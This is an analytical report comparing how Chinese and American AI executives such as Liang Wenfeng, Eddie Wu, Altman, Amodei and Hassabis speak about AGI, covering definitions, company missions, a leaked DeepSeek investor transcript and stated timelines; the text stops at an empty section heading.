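# How Chinese and American AI executives talk about AGI

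## The leaders, the terms and the evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that would match people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and so are DeepSeek, Alibaba and several younger Chinese firms. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, an article by a regular participant in talks between Chinese, American and European experts, says that Americans debate almost daily when AGI will arrive and whether they are racing China to it, while official Chinese statements stay cautious and seldom discuss the concept.

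The Chinese government's statements are a poor guide to what Chinese executives say about AGI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a written debate over whether China was racing to AGI. The newsletter found little sign of a race in government policy, but it described start-up founders such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot as dreaming of AGI.

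### The people compared

| Leader | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI (San Francisco) | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (San Francisco) | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind (London) | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | Founder; also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Eddie Wu | Alibaba (Hangzhou) | Chief executive |
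| Zhang Peng | Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai (Beijing) | Chief executive |
| Tang Jie | Zhipu | Founder; professor at Tsinghua University |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot AI (Beijing) | Founder and chief executive |
| Yan Junjie | MiniMax (Shanghai) | Founder and chief executive |
| Yao Shunyu | Tencent (Shenzhen) | Chief AI scientist; formerly a researcher at OpenAI |
| Robin Li | Baidu (Beijing) | Co-founder and chief executive |

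Google DeepMind is hard to place in a two-country comparison. Its headquarters are in London and its head is British. This report includes it among "American labs" only because its owner is American.

The leaders' jobs also differ. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run organisations whose main business is frontier AI. Their nearest Chinese counterparts are Liang, Zhang, Yang and Yan. Wu and Li run large internet companies whose businesses include online shopping, search and cloud services, and Yao is a scientist at another large internet company. Geopolitechs points out that remarks about AGI from Chinese companies are often personal views, because the company has no agreed definition of the term.

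### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI vary enough to change the meaning of a prediction. When Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023, Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the new company would work on "real human-level artificial intelligence". In a statement quoted by ChinaTalk, Wu expects AGI to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. ChinaTalk's own working definition is stricter, requiring systems to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains. Two people judging the same systems could therefore announce AGI years apart if one used Wu's threshold and the other used ChinaTalk's.

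Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. A timeline is a stated date or range of dates for when AGI or ASI will arrive. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A company releases a model with open weights when it publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that anyone can download and run the model. Chinese executives generally call this "open source" (开源), and translators do the same, although open source in the strict sense also includes what is needed to rebuild the model, such as its training data.

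The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, combines 通用, "general" or "for general use", with the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. It began as a direct equivalent of the English. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order and kept "AGI" only because people might misconstrue "GAI".

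Chinese writers also use the term for something less ambitious, an AI system that can do many kinds of task where older systems did one. In spring 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for officials to 重视通用人工智能发展. A translator could write "attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence", in which case China's leaders would appear to have endorsed building a machine that equals the human mind, or end the phrase with "general-purpose AI", in which case they would appear to have asked for better chatbots.

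The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate prefers the modest reading. A couple of months after the meeting, an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, cited the meeting and explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with general-purpose AI. The believer replies that everyone was talking about human-level AI that spring and the Politburo can hardly have missed it. Hannas and Chang reject the distinction. They told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

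A pattern across thousands of documents can have exceptions, and a Politburo readout is a likely one because officials wrote it for other officials to apply. There is less doubt about what executives mean. Liang uses "AGI" in Latin letters in his Chinese interviews, and DeepSeek talks of human level, which both suggest more than the modest reading. That reading is still a real possibility where a company uses only the Chinese term, especially in a speech to officials.

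### Ranking the evidence

Signed essays are the best evidence of what a leader wants the public to think he believes, because he chose the words and the date, and critics can quote him later. Recorded interviews come next. The words are still his, but the interviewer picks the questions and an editor may cut the answers. Liang has given two notable interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌), in May 2023 and July 2024. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 Reuters profile reprinted by Fidelity, reports that he had otherwise stayed mostly out of the public eye.

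Official forums rank third. It is clear who spoke and when, but the host, often the state, sets the subject and chooses the guests. Attendance can also be informative. In November 2025, the six best-known young technology firms of Hangzhou shared a stage at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Every founder attended except DeepSeek's, and one of the company's researchers spoke instead, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

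Company filings, such as prospectuses, rank fourth. False statements in them can bring legal penalties, so they are strong evidence on revenue or spending. They are weaker evidence of anyone's convictions, because lawyers draft them and they aren't one person's statement. Leaked remarks rank last because nobody vouches for the wording.

This order reflects how sure a reader can be that the leader said the words. Leaders may be franker in the less certain sources, because they have less reason to polish their words in private than when writing for the public.

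### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

That tension matters most for a document that *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) calls the industry's clearest glimpse yet into Liang's mind. In July 2026 a 42-page PDF spread across Chinese social media under a title presenting it as the transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"; Yao Yun, 姚赟, 2026) reproduces its explanatory note. The note dates the text to 16 July and names an audio file, "deepseek 0520.m4a", recorded on 20 May and about 3 hours 44 minutes long. Speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it, without separating the speakers. The note adds that some names and numbers may be wrong and refers readers to the original recording. Yao searched the Chinese and foreign internet for that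 recording and did not find it.

DeepSeek has not authenticated the document, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li (2026) reported on the affair in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. There is still good reason to think the meeting took place. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a digest by Li Lei and Wen Menghua (李蕾 and 温梦华, 2026) in the *National Business Daily*, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the May meeting and called the contents credible. Bloomberg had also reported on 22 May, two months before the PDF surfaced, that Liang had told investors again that he was committed to AGI and open source.

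Nobody has established who leaked the text or why. Some commentators in China suspected that financial backers leaked it to attract interest in DeepSeek's second funding round, according to HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？*. If so, the plan failed. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that Liang suspended the round, partly out of frustration at the online reports.

The exact wording of Liang's remarks is much less certain than the fact that the event took place. One English version, Koutian Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, contains 118 numbered remarks by Liang, each followed by a "2030 note" by Wu. The notes, several of them longer than the remarks they follow, contain Wu's own forecasts about agents, companies and jobs, which could easily be mistaken for DeepSeek's position. The remarks themselves were edited twice,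 first by Tencent Tech, a news outlet owned by one of DeepSeek's investors.

In the eleventh remark, Liang appears to offer "not open-sourcing" as an example of his company's restraint. Koutian Wu flags this as a possible transcription error, since Liang otherwise defends open source. In a collection of 52 quotations, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he says the opposite, that open-sourcing is how DeepSeek gives up some of its gains to others. That version fits the rest of the meeting, though elsewhere also cautions that its wording may depart from the original.

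The Low Down, a newsletter from the Singapore firm Momentum Works, published questions and answers in English that contain another slip. An investor asks about a coding agent catching up with "the MILES/office level", and the editors explain "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training framework. But a company does not catch up with its own framework, so the software more likely garbled Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models, though no source confirms this.

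Uncertainty about who is speaking is a smaller problem and mostly affects the final part of the text, since Li and Wen describe two and a half hours of presentation by Liang followed by about an hour of questions. The long Chinese text that Gelonghui carried opens under Liang's name, and The Low Down puts his name on every answer, but according to the PDF's note the speakers were not separated, so these labels are probably editors' inferences. The bilingual edition from Sinocism (2026) is a step further from the original speech, because Anthropic's Claude translated it from a Chinese outlet's edited text and a human editor then revised the English. Arguments that Liang develops at length and that several versions share therefore deserve some weight, but an isolated figure or striking phrase is weak evidence.

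### Who gets heard

Altman and Amodei publish long essays in English under their own names. Most Chinese founders rarely speak at length in public, and when they do, English readers see only what someone else has selected. ChinaTalk's debate includes only a phrase or two from each of Tang, Yang and Yan, which shows that they talk about AGI but not what they expect of it. The Low Down printed only selected exchanges from the DeepSeek meeting, saying that parts of the transcript were more sensitive and that it had chosen the investment community's core questions. A reader who relied on those exchanges might conclude that Liang thinks mainly about investors' questions.

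The leak has also led people to treat Liang as representative of China's whole AI industry. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls him unusual among China's technology elite, less attuned to commercial and political trends than his peers. If that is right, the Chinese founder English readers know most about is among the least typical. The lack of English statements from other founders is weak evidence that they have said nothing in Chinese, and even weaker evidence that they have no opinion.

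### Four explanations

Suppose a Chinese chief executive never mentions human extinction. He may not expect it (belief), or he may expect it but think officials would dislike hearing so (politics). He may be addressing customers who want cheap, reliable software (audience), or his firm may be too far behind the frontier for such a warning from him to sound serious (market position). Readers can rarely tell these explanations apart from a single statement, but they may be able to by comparing statements made before and after circumstances change.

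If leaders talk about AGI differently because they expect different things from it, each should say much the same thing to officials, investors and customers, in public and in private, and keep saying it as his company's fortunes change. Liang's stated aim passes a first test of this consistency, because he named AGI as the goal in 2023, when few people had heard of DeepSeek, and again in the leaked transcript three years later. But an aim is easier to keep constant than a predicted date for AGI or a fear about it.

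The politics explanation is that executives talk about AGI as they do because governments reward some statements and punish others. Only this explanation predicts that executives in one country will shift their language together soon after the official line changes, regardless of their firms' size or customers.

The audience explanation is that leaders tell the investors, recruits and customers they need what those people want to hear. If so, the same person should describe AGI differently to different listeners within a few weeks, even when neither policy nor the firm's standing has changed. Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said in remarks transcribed by Geopolitechs that most company people who discuss AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money and attract public attention. Zhu is not neutral, since he promotes a rival route to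 AGI, but his claim can be tested, because such talk should increase before a funding round and decrease afterwards. The DeepSeek transcript is not enough to settle the question. Liang may have felt less need to consider the public in a closed meeting, but he wanted money from his listeners, and the backers of that round came to include a state investment fund.

The market position explanation is that executives talk about AGI differently because some firms lead with ample computing power while others follow with little. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, or some $17.5 billion a year; Amazon's capital spending in 2024 alone was $77.8 billion, by ChinaTalk's figures. If the explanation is right, nationality should matter little among firms of equal rank, and a Chinese company that took the lead would begin to sound like OpenAI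 or Anthropic. The effects of position and politics are hard to separate, however, because American export controls are one reason Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips. Comparing companies within China helps, since they answer to the same government and face the same controls but have very different amounts of computing power.

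## What the companies say they exist to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include the good of humanity and some form of caution in their missions. The Chinese companies mostly state only a goal. The missions can be compared by their goal, their intended beneficiary, and any safety condition, meaning a commitment that limits how the company pursues the goal.

### Eight missions

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI intends to try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve the same result. It therefore promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing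 with that project and start helping it. None of the other seven companies makes a comparable promise in its mission, although OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would itself judge whether a rival qualified.

Anthropic's mission is to ensure that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". The company is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its legal charter. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither statement uses the term AGI, which Amodei dislikes. He prefers "powerful AI". Safety is closer to being the goal of the mission than a condition on it, because little of the mission would remain without the word "safely".

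DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The company's current mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", adds a safety condition and a named beneficiary. The founders were discussing the dangers of AI long before they put "responsibly" in the mission, so a slogan as short as their original one can be an incomplete guide to what a company's founders think.

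DeepSeek's slogan is as spare as DeepMind's first one. In its introduction to a translation of Yu's 2024 interview with Liang, ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek speaks only of "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", with no mention of safety, competition or what is at stake for humanity. Moonshot says it is looking for the best way to convert energy into intelligence. MiniMax says it is working towards AGI under the motto "Intelligence with Everyone". Zhipu's Chinese slogan is 让机器像人一样思考, "make machines think like people", but in English, as Z.ai, it says it is working on AGI to benefit humanity. Alibaba's mission, which long predates the current interest in AI, is "to make it easy to do business anywhere".

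| Company | Goal | Beneficiary | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI with good effects | All of humanity | Yes, including a promise to stop competing |
| Anthropic | Safe transition through transformative AI | Humanity | Yes, within the goal itself |
| Google DeepMind, 2010 | Solving intelligence | None named | None |
| Google DeepMind, now | Building AI | Humanity | Yes, in one word: "responsibly" |
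| DeepSeek | AGI | None named | None |
| Zhipu | Machines that think like people; AGI in English | None in Chinese; humanity in English | None |
| Moonshot | Converting energy into intelligence | None named | None |
| MiniMax | AGI | "Everyone" | None |
| Alibaba | Easier business | Businesses | None |

None of the companies names a nation as the beneficiary or ASI as the goal. The clearest difference between the countries is in the last column, but part of it comes from comparing a charter several paragraphs long with slogans of a few words. Also, not all American labs attach a condition. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, which is much closer to DeepSeek's emphasis on curiosity than to OpenAI's charter. Of Zhipu's two versions, only the one written for foreigners mentions humanity. The audience explanation would predict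 this, but one company's marketing copy is weak evidence.

### DeepSeek: AGI before profit

Liang has explained in interviews what the slogan means in practice. When Yu spoke to him for Waves in July 2024, DeepSeek had just started a price war in China with its V2 model. Most Chinese developers were copying the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and Yu asked why DeepSeek had designed a new structure instead. Liang replied that copying Llama was reasonable for a company that wanted products quickly. "But our destination is AGI," he said, and that required new structures that could get more capability out of limited resources.

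Liang estimated that the best Chinese models lagged the best foreign ones by a factor of two in structure and training and by another factor of two in data efficiency, so they needed about four times the computing power for the same result. V2's new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, used 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design. AGI therefore gave Liang a reason to choose one research project over another. He also told Yu that DeepSeek's ultimate goal was still AGI and that providing cloud services was not its main goal.

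Yu's admiring article introduces Liang as one of the few people in Chinese technology who put right and wrong before profit and loss. Readers can check DeepSeek's conduct without relying on that praise. The company had no consumer app and had taken no outside money, and by Yu's count it was the only one of China's seven leading model start-ups to concentrate on research alone.

Two years later, DeepSeek had raised outside money. *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a July 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, put the company's valuation at about US$52 billion after its first funding round. The round raised 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. If the leaked transcript is accurate, Liang told his new backers in May that AGI still came before maximising profit.

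His argument was partly commercial. In Koutian Wu's translation, he said he had no doubt that AGI would be enormously valuable, so he would rather raise his chances of building it than worry about his share of the proceeds. He compared AGI to a watermelon and today's products to sesame seeds. When millions of people suddenly began using DeepSeek in early 2025, he said, the company tried to serve them well but did not try to keep them or make money from them. He saw consumer and business products as by-products of the work on AGI, and he had no wish to build the next super-app, an app like WeChat that handles everything from messages to payments, or to become the next ByteDance or Tencent.

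Liang called this attitude "restraint" (克制), which in the leaked remarks applies to profits, users and product lines. An English reader might take the word for caution about the technology, but Liang does not suggest that DeepSeek should limit what its models can do. The slogan includes neither a beneficiary nor a safety condition. In the remarks, Liang says that he and his colleagues began with goodwill towards the world and the belief that their work would be useful to humanity, but he does not add a safety condition.

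It is also unclear how much profit DeepSeek gives up. Feng calls its pricing low-margin, but TechNode reports that the company sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months. Liang told the investors that they could depreciate Nvidia chips over five years. On those figures, each machine earns roughly six times its purchase price over five years, before electricity and staff. Liang used the same multiple, and someone at the meeting objected that the profit was too high. Liang also claimed that doubling the price would barely reduce demand and would nearly double revenue. If so, DeepSeek is giving up a lot of money, even though its margins are not thin.

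DeepSeek has not yet had to choose between AGI and survival. Asked how he would balance research against the demands of public shareholders, Liang said he wanted both, and that if technical progress stopped, selling access to DeepSeek's models could support a listed company. He rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, saying that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, had to support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent". The priority he described will be tested only when a profitable product competes with research for the same chips.

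### Alibaba: a shopping company aims at superintelligence

Eddie Wu went further than Liang. On 24 September 2025 he opened the Apsara Conference, Alibaba's annual cloud-computing event in Hangzhou, by saying that AGI was now certain and was only a starting point. He said the final aim was ASI, which would be able to improve itself. He expected AGI to free people from most of their daily work, and ASI to tackle unsolved problems in medicine, materials and energy.

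He described three stages on the way there. In the first, which he called the emergence of intelligence, AI learns from the written record of human knowledge until it can reason about almost any subject. In the second, autonomous action, AI assists people by using software tools and carrying out tasks. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage. In the third, self-iteration, AI surpasses people. He said it would need direct access to raw data from the physical world and the ability to learn on its own to do this.

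To carry out the roadmap, Wu promised to add to Alibaba's three-year, 380 billion yuan infrastructure plan, which was already under way. He expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

Commentators saw the speech as a break with Chinese corporate habit. Liang had described that habit to Yu a year earlier, saying that for thirty years Chinese companies had let others invent and had concentrated on making money from the results. Chinese founders, including Liang, had talked about AGI before. But Liang ran a small research company with his own money, while Wu ran one of the country's largest listed companies and was setting a goal beyond the one in most American labs' missions.

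The budget is weaker evidence of conviction than the speech made it seem, because the plan came seven months before the roadmap and Alibaba had reaffirmed it to investors in late August. Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of that earnings call, lists the 380 billion yuan alongside another 50 billion for Alibaba's consumer business. It attributes the growth to demand for cloud services, with revenue from outside customers up 26% in a year. A company could spend the same money just to meet that demand, without believing in superintelligence. But Wu had also talked about AGI outside conferences, telling investors in February that it was Alibaba's primary objective.

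### A shared way of writing about AGI

Wu's confidence that AGI is coming resembles Altman's and Amodei's. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that the two Americans build their visions of the future in the same way, despite their different styles. The paper compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words from September 2024, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which followed in October and is ten times as long.

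"Imaginary" in the title is a term from the sociology of science for a vision of a desirable future that institutions promote in public until people come to share it. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that looks at how a writer's wording and structure give some people authority and leave other possibilities out. Barkett first examines each essay's argument and treatment of risk separately, then compares the two and finds four moves in both, despite their differences in length and tone.

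In his essay, Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, but he then makes prophecies of his own, forecasting cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. He and Altman both present AGI as where history was already heading. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next, while Amodei argues that humanity was already moving towards democracy and that AI can get it there sooner. When they admit a risk, they quickly make it part of the hopeful story. Altman, for example, raises the loss of jobs and then recalls that nobody now wishes to be a lamplighter. Both men describe a future that only companies like theirs can deliver, but they hardly mention those companies as businesses, and neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors.

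Barkett reasons that two rivals have strong reasons to sound different, so if their essays still share a structure, something about their position must be causing it. The argument is suggestive, but it rests on only two essays. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness, and that the method cannot show whether readers believed what they read. The moves are also less distinct than the scheme requires. The only example of Altman disclaiming prophecy is a sentence admitting that the story will not be entirely positive, which looks more like an admission of risk. A sincere forecaster who expected AGI to transform medicine might write much as Amodei did, so the analysis is better evidence of how the two men persuade than of what they believe.

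Wu's speech is only a rough test of Barkett's claim, which covers companies at the technical frontier that emphasise safety, address policymakers and say that civilisation is at stake. Alibaba fits that description poorly. Wu does appeal to inevitability, calling AGI a certainty and describing its successor in stages. The other moves are mostly missing. He doesn't profess any reluctance to prophesy, and he says little about danger. He promotes Alibaba's Qwen models and cloud service by name rather than keeping the company in the background, and predicts that the world will have only five or six cloud platforms of the largest kind.

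Talk of inevitability therefore does not depend on holding the position that OpenAI and Anthropic share, but the modesty and the silence about business may. A simpler explanation for the modesty and the silence is the occasion. Wu was speaking to cloud customers at his own company's event, where a sales pitch is normal, while Altman and Amodei were writing for the general public on their personal websites. Barkett compared two essays of the same kind to avoid this problem.

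### Executives who put applications first

Liang and Wu don't fit neatly with the common claim that American companies pursue AGI while Chinese ones care only about applications, but many other Chinese executives fit it better. Robin Li of Baidu told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that foundation models, open or closed, were worthless without applications. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, talks about AI mainly as something to fit into WeChat. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration*, he told staff at an annual gathering that WeChat would not have a single central AI assistant and that users would decide when and where to turn AI on.

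The claim was also a fair description of how most Chinese start-ups behaved in 2024. Liang did not dispute it when Yu asked him why Chinese companies rushed to commercialise. He blamed old habits and a particular phase of the economy, and thought China lacked confidence and experience in organising talented people more than it lacked capital. By his account, the companies had not firmly concluded that AGI was impossible or unimportant, and their preference for applications could change quickly.

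Some American executives say similar things. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies' claims to have reached AGI were "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that the real benchmark was economic growth. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce has compared talk of AGI to hypnosis. Like Ma, both men run large companies that sell software to existing customers. Differences between the three specialist American labs and Tencent and Baidu may therefore reflect the type of company as well as the country.

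Many executives fit neither camp. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, said he joined the company largely for its problems and its products, in remarks translated in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI*. Products matter to his research because they show where more training would create value and give AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, somewhere to act. An agent cannot order a meal without a food-delivery tool. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026) quotes his aim as building a long-term organisation in China "based on AGI", with foundation models, products and frontier research in balance. Tencent's chief executive, by contrast, talks about WeChat. Microsoft has a similar mix. Nine months after Nadella's interview, it set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

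Chinese companies other than DeepSeek are also interested in AGI. In January 2026 Zhipu, which had just gone public, and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists the keynote speakers as Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Yao and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. Companies indifferent to AGI would have had no reason to send their leading researchers, though the event's name alone is weak evidence of anyone's convictions.

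Some American labs now pay more attention to applications than DeepSeek does. An investor at Liang's meeting noted that Anthropic was building products for finance and law and moving towards healthcare, and asked whether DeepSeek would follow. In The Low Down's version, Liang answered that specialised agents were a lower priority than a general one, and that coding should come first.

Executives' goals differ more within each country than between the two countries. Liang is closer to Altman than to Ma, and Nadella is closer to Robin Li than to Amodei. These hand-picked examples cannot show what the average executive thinks, but they do rule out the claim that Chinese companies care only about applications. Safety conditions divide more clearly by country. All three American labs now have one in their missions, but none of the five Chinese companies does, not even those that name AGI as their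 goal.

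## When leaders say AGI will arrive

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all given dates for AGI, or something close to dates, since 2023. Liang and Robin Li have each given a number of years too. But Chinese executives also describe the future of AI by listing the capabilities it still lacks and the order in which they expect to build them.

| Date | Speaker | Target | Timing | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
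| May 2023 | Altman and two colleagues | AI that exceeds experts in most domains | "Conceivable" within ten years | OpenAI post |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | Human-level AI | A few years, perhaps within a decade | *Wall Street Journal* event |
| August 2023 | Amodei | AI that seems like an educated person in an hour's conversation | Possibly two or three years | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| May 2024 | Robin Li | AI as smart as a human | More than ten years | VivaTech conference, Paris |
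| July 2024 | Liang | AGI, undefined | "Two, five, or ten years" | Interview with Waves, in Chinese |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" | *The Intelligence Age* |
| October 2024 | Amodei | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | "As early as 2026" | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Human-level AI | Probably three to five years | Big Technology interview |
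| March 2025 | Anthropic | AI at Nobel level in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Submission to the White House |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | An AI successor built without people | Roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | Reported by The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | Interview after Google I/O |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AGI | "About this time" | Launch of GPT-6 Astra |
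| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | *Research acceleration*, a company post |

OpenAI and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, were describing AI that does AI research, which could exist before AI matches people at most other work. OpenAI's date is also a target, and a company can set a target it doesn't expect to meet.

In his best-known remark of early 2025, Altman said OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the remark with forecasts by Amodei and Hassabis as evidence that the industry's leaders expect AGI soon. That is a fair reading of Altman's mood, but he could know how to build AGI without knowing when it will be finished. The paper also defines AGI more strictly than Amodei defines "powerful AI". It requires AGI to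 match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while Amodei requires powerful AI to beat a Nobel Prize winner only in most relevant fields.

### Hassabis's date and his adjectives

Hassabis has been the most consistent of the three. His January 2025 forecast of three to five years meant 2028 to 2030. In May 2026, he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though he now thought 2029 was possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He said he was more confident because the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to the progress of AI agents. In a later interview, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, according to a summary in the newsletter The AI Corner.

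Hassabis's language changed much more. At Davos in January 2026, he dismissed Elon Musk's talk of the singularity as "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The singularity is the point at which AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow. By June, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) was quoting his prediction that people would look back in ten years and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

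On 5 August, Hassabis told his staff that AGI felt "close at hand". *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) includes the message and announces that he was handing the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis stayed on as chair of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, though ChinaTalk described the move as a resignation from Google. He gave the nearness of AGI as a reason for the change, so he had cause to stress it that day.

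These remarks are compatible, since foothills come before the summit and four years may feel close to someone who has worked on AGI all his life. Hassabis had moved his forecast by one year at most, but a reader who went only by his adjectives would conclude that he had brought it forward by years.

### Chinese dates and Chinese stages

When Yu asked how long AGI would take, Liang said "two, five, or ten years" and added that it would in any case happen within our lifetimes. He said that even people inside DeepSeek did not agree on a roadmap. The company had bet on three areas: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality, which means handling images and sound as well as text. He thought mathematics and code were natural testing grounds because, as in the board game Go, a system can check its own answers and so teach itself.

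Robin Li had said two months earlier that AGI was more than ten years away. Liang's forecast was therefore closer to those of his American counterparts than to Li's. Liang's range, mid-2026 to mid-2034, includes Hassabis's 2030 and Amodei's 2026. It also includes Altman's "few thousand days" if a few means three, which would put superintelligence in December 2032. A range that wide overlaps with almost any forecast, but it still counts against the idea that Chinese founders as a group expect AGI much later than American executives do.

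Eddie Wu's three stages towards superintelligence are an example of the other Chinese form. He gave a year, 2032, for Alibaba's energy use but none for the arrival of ASI. Tang Jie of Zhipu took a similar approach in his January 2026 speech at AGI-Next, which ChinaTalk translated in abridged form. He named three things people do far better than current models: combining sight, sound and touch into one perception; remembering and continuing to learn; and reflecting on themselves.

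Tang also said that once a model can combine its senses, it can take on long tasks in people's working environments. When it can finish those tasks, it will have acquired what he called an occupation (工种), and only then can it enter the physical world in a robot's body. He described AGI as very long-term work and thought this made it worth investing in. He did think that the current year, 2026, might be an explosive one for the use of AI in science.

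Predicting an order of events, as Tang does, commits the speaker to less than giving a date. Tang will be wrong if capable household robots appear before AI can finish a long office task, but not merely because ten years pass.

In the leaked DeepSeek transcript from May 2026, investors asked Liang twice when continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning after its training ends, would arrive. In the version published by The Low Down, he gave no date either time. He said that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked, and that DeepSeek had promising ideas but had not made any of them work. He did give a timeline for China's shortage of high-quality training data, which he said would be largely solved within a year. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) advertises Liang's AGI roadmap as having "dates attached", so he may have been more specific in parts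 of the meeting that The Low Down left out.

### Same expectations, dates ten years apart

Executives who expect the same future can give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. For example, two executives might both expect AI to do most office work by 2029, and robots to cook, clean and mend a boiler as well as people by 2039. If the first takes AGI to mean AI that does most office work, he will say it arrives in 2029. If the second thinks a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world, he will say 2039. Headlines would call the first an optimist and the second a sceptic.

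Definitions of AGI leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "economically valuable work" but does not specify how much of that work is physical. Whether a system meets Wu's threshold of 80% of human capabilities depends on which capabilities he counts.

Liang seems to have moved from one side of the example towards the other. In 2024 he told Yu that AGI might require engagement with the real human world. In the 2026 transcript he expects that engagement to come after AGI. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models (AI systems that learn how physical surroundings behave) irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence, and that he expects AI to solve robotics once it can improve itself. If he shared the expectations in the example, dropping the physical requirement could make his date for AGI ten years earlier, even if his view of the technology hadn't changed.

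Speakers can also choose different points on the same forecast. Suppose two executives both define AGI as AI that does most office work, and both see a 10% chance of it by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040. One can honestly say "as early as 2027" while the other says "around 2030". Amodei's "as early as 2026" was an early possibility, while Hassabis's 50% by 2030 is a midpoint, so the four-year gap greatly overstates their disagreement.

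### Forecasts that have come due

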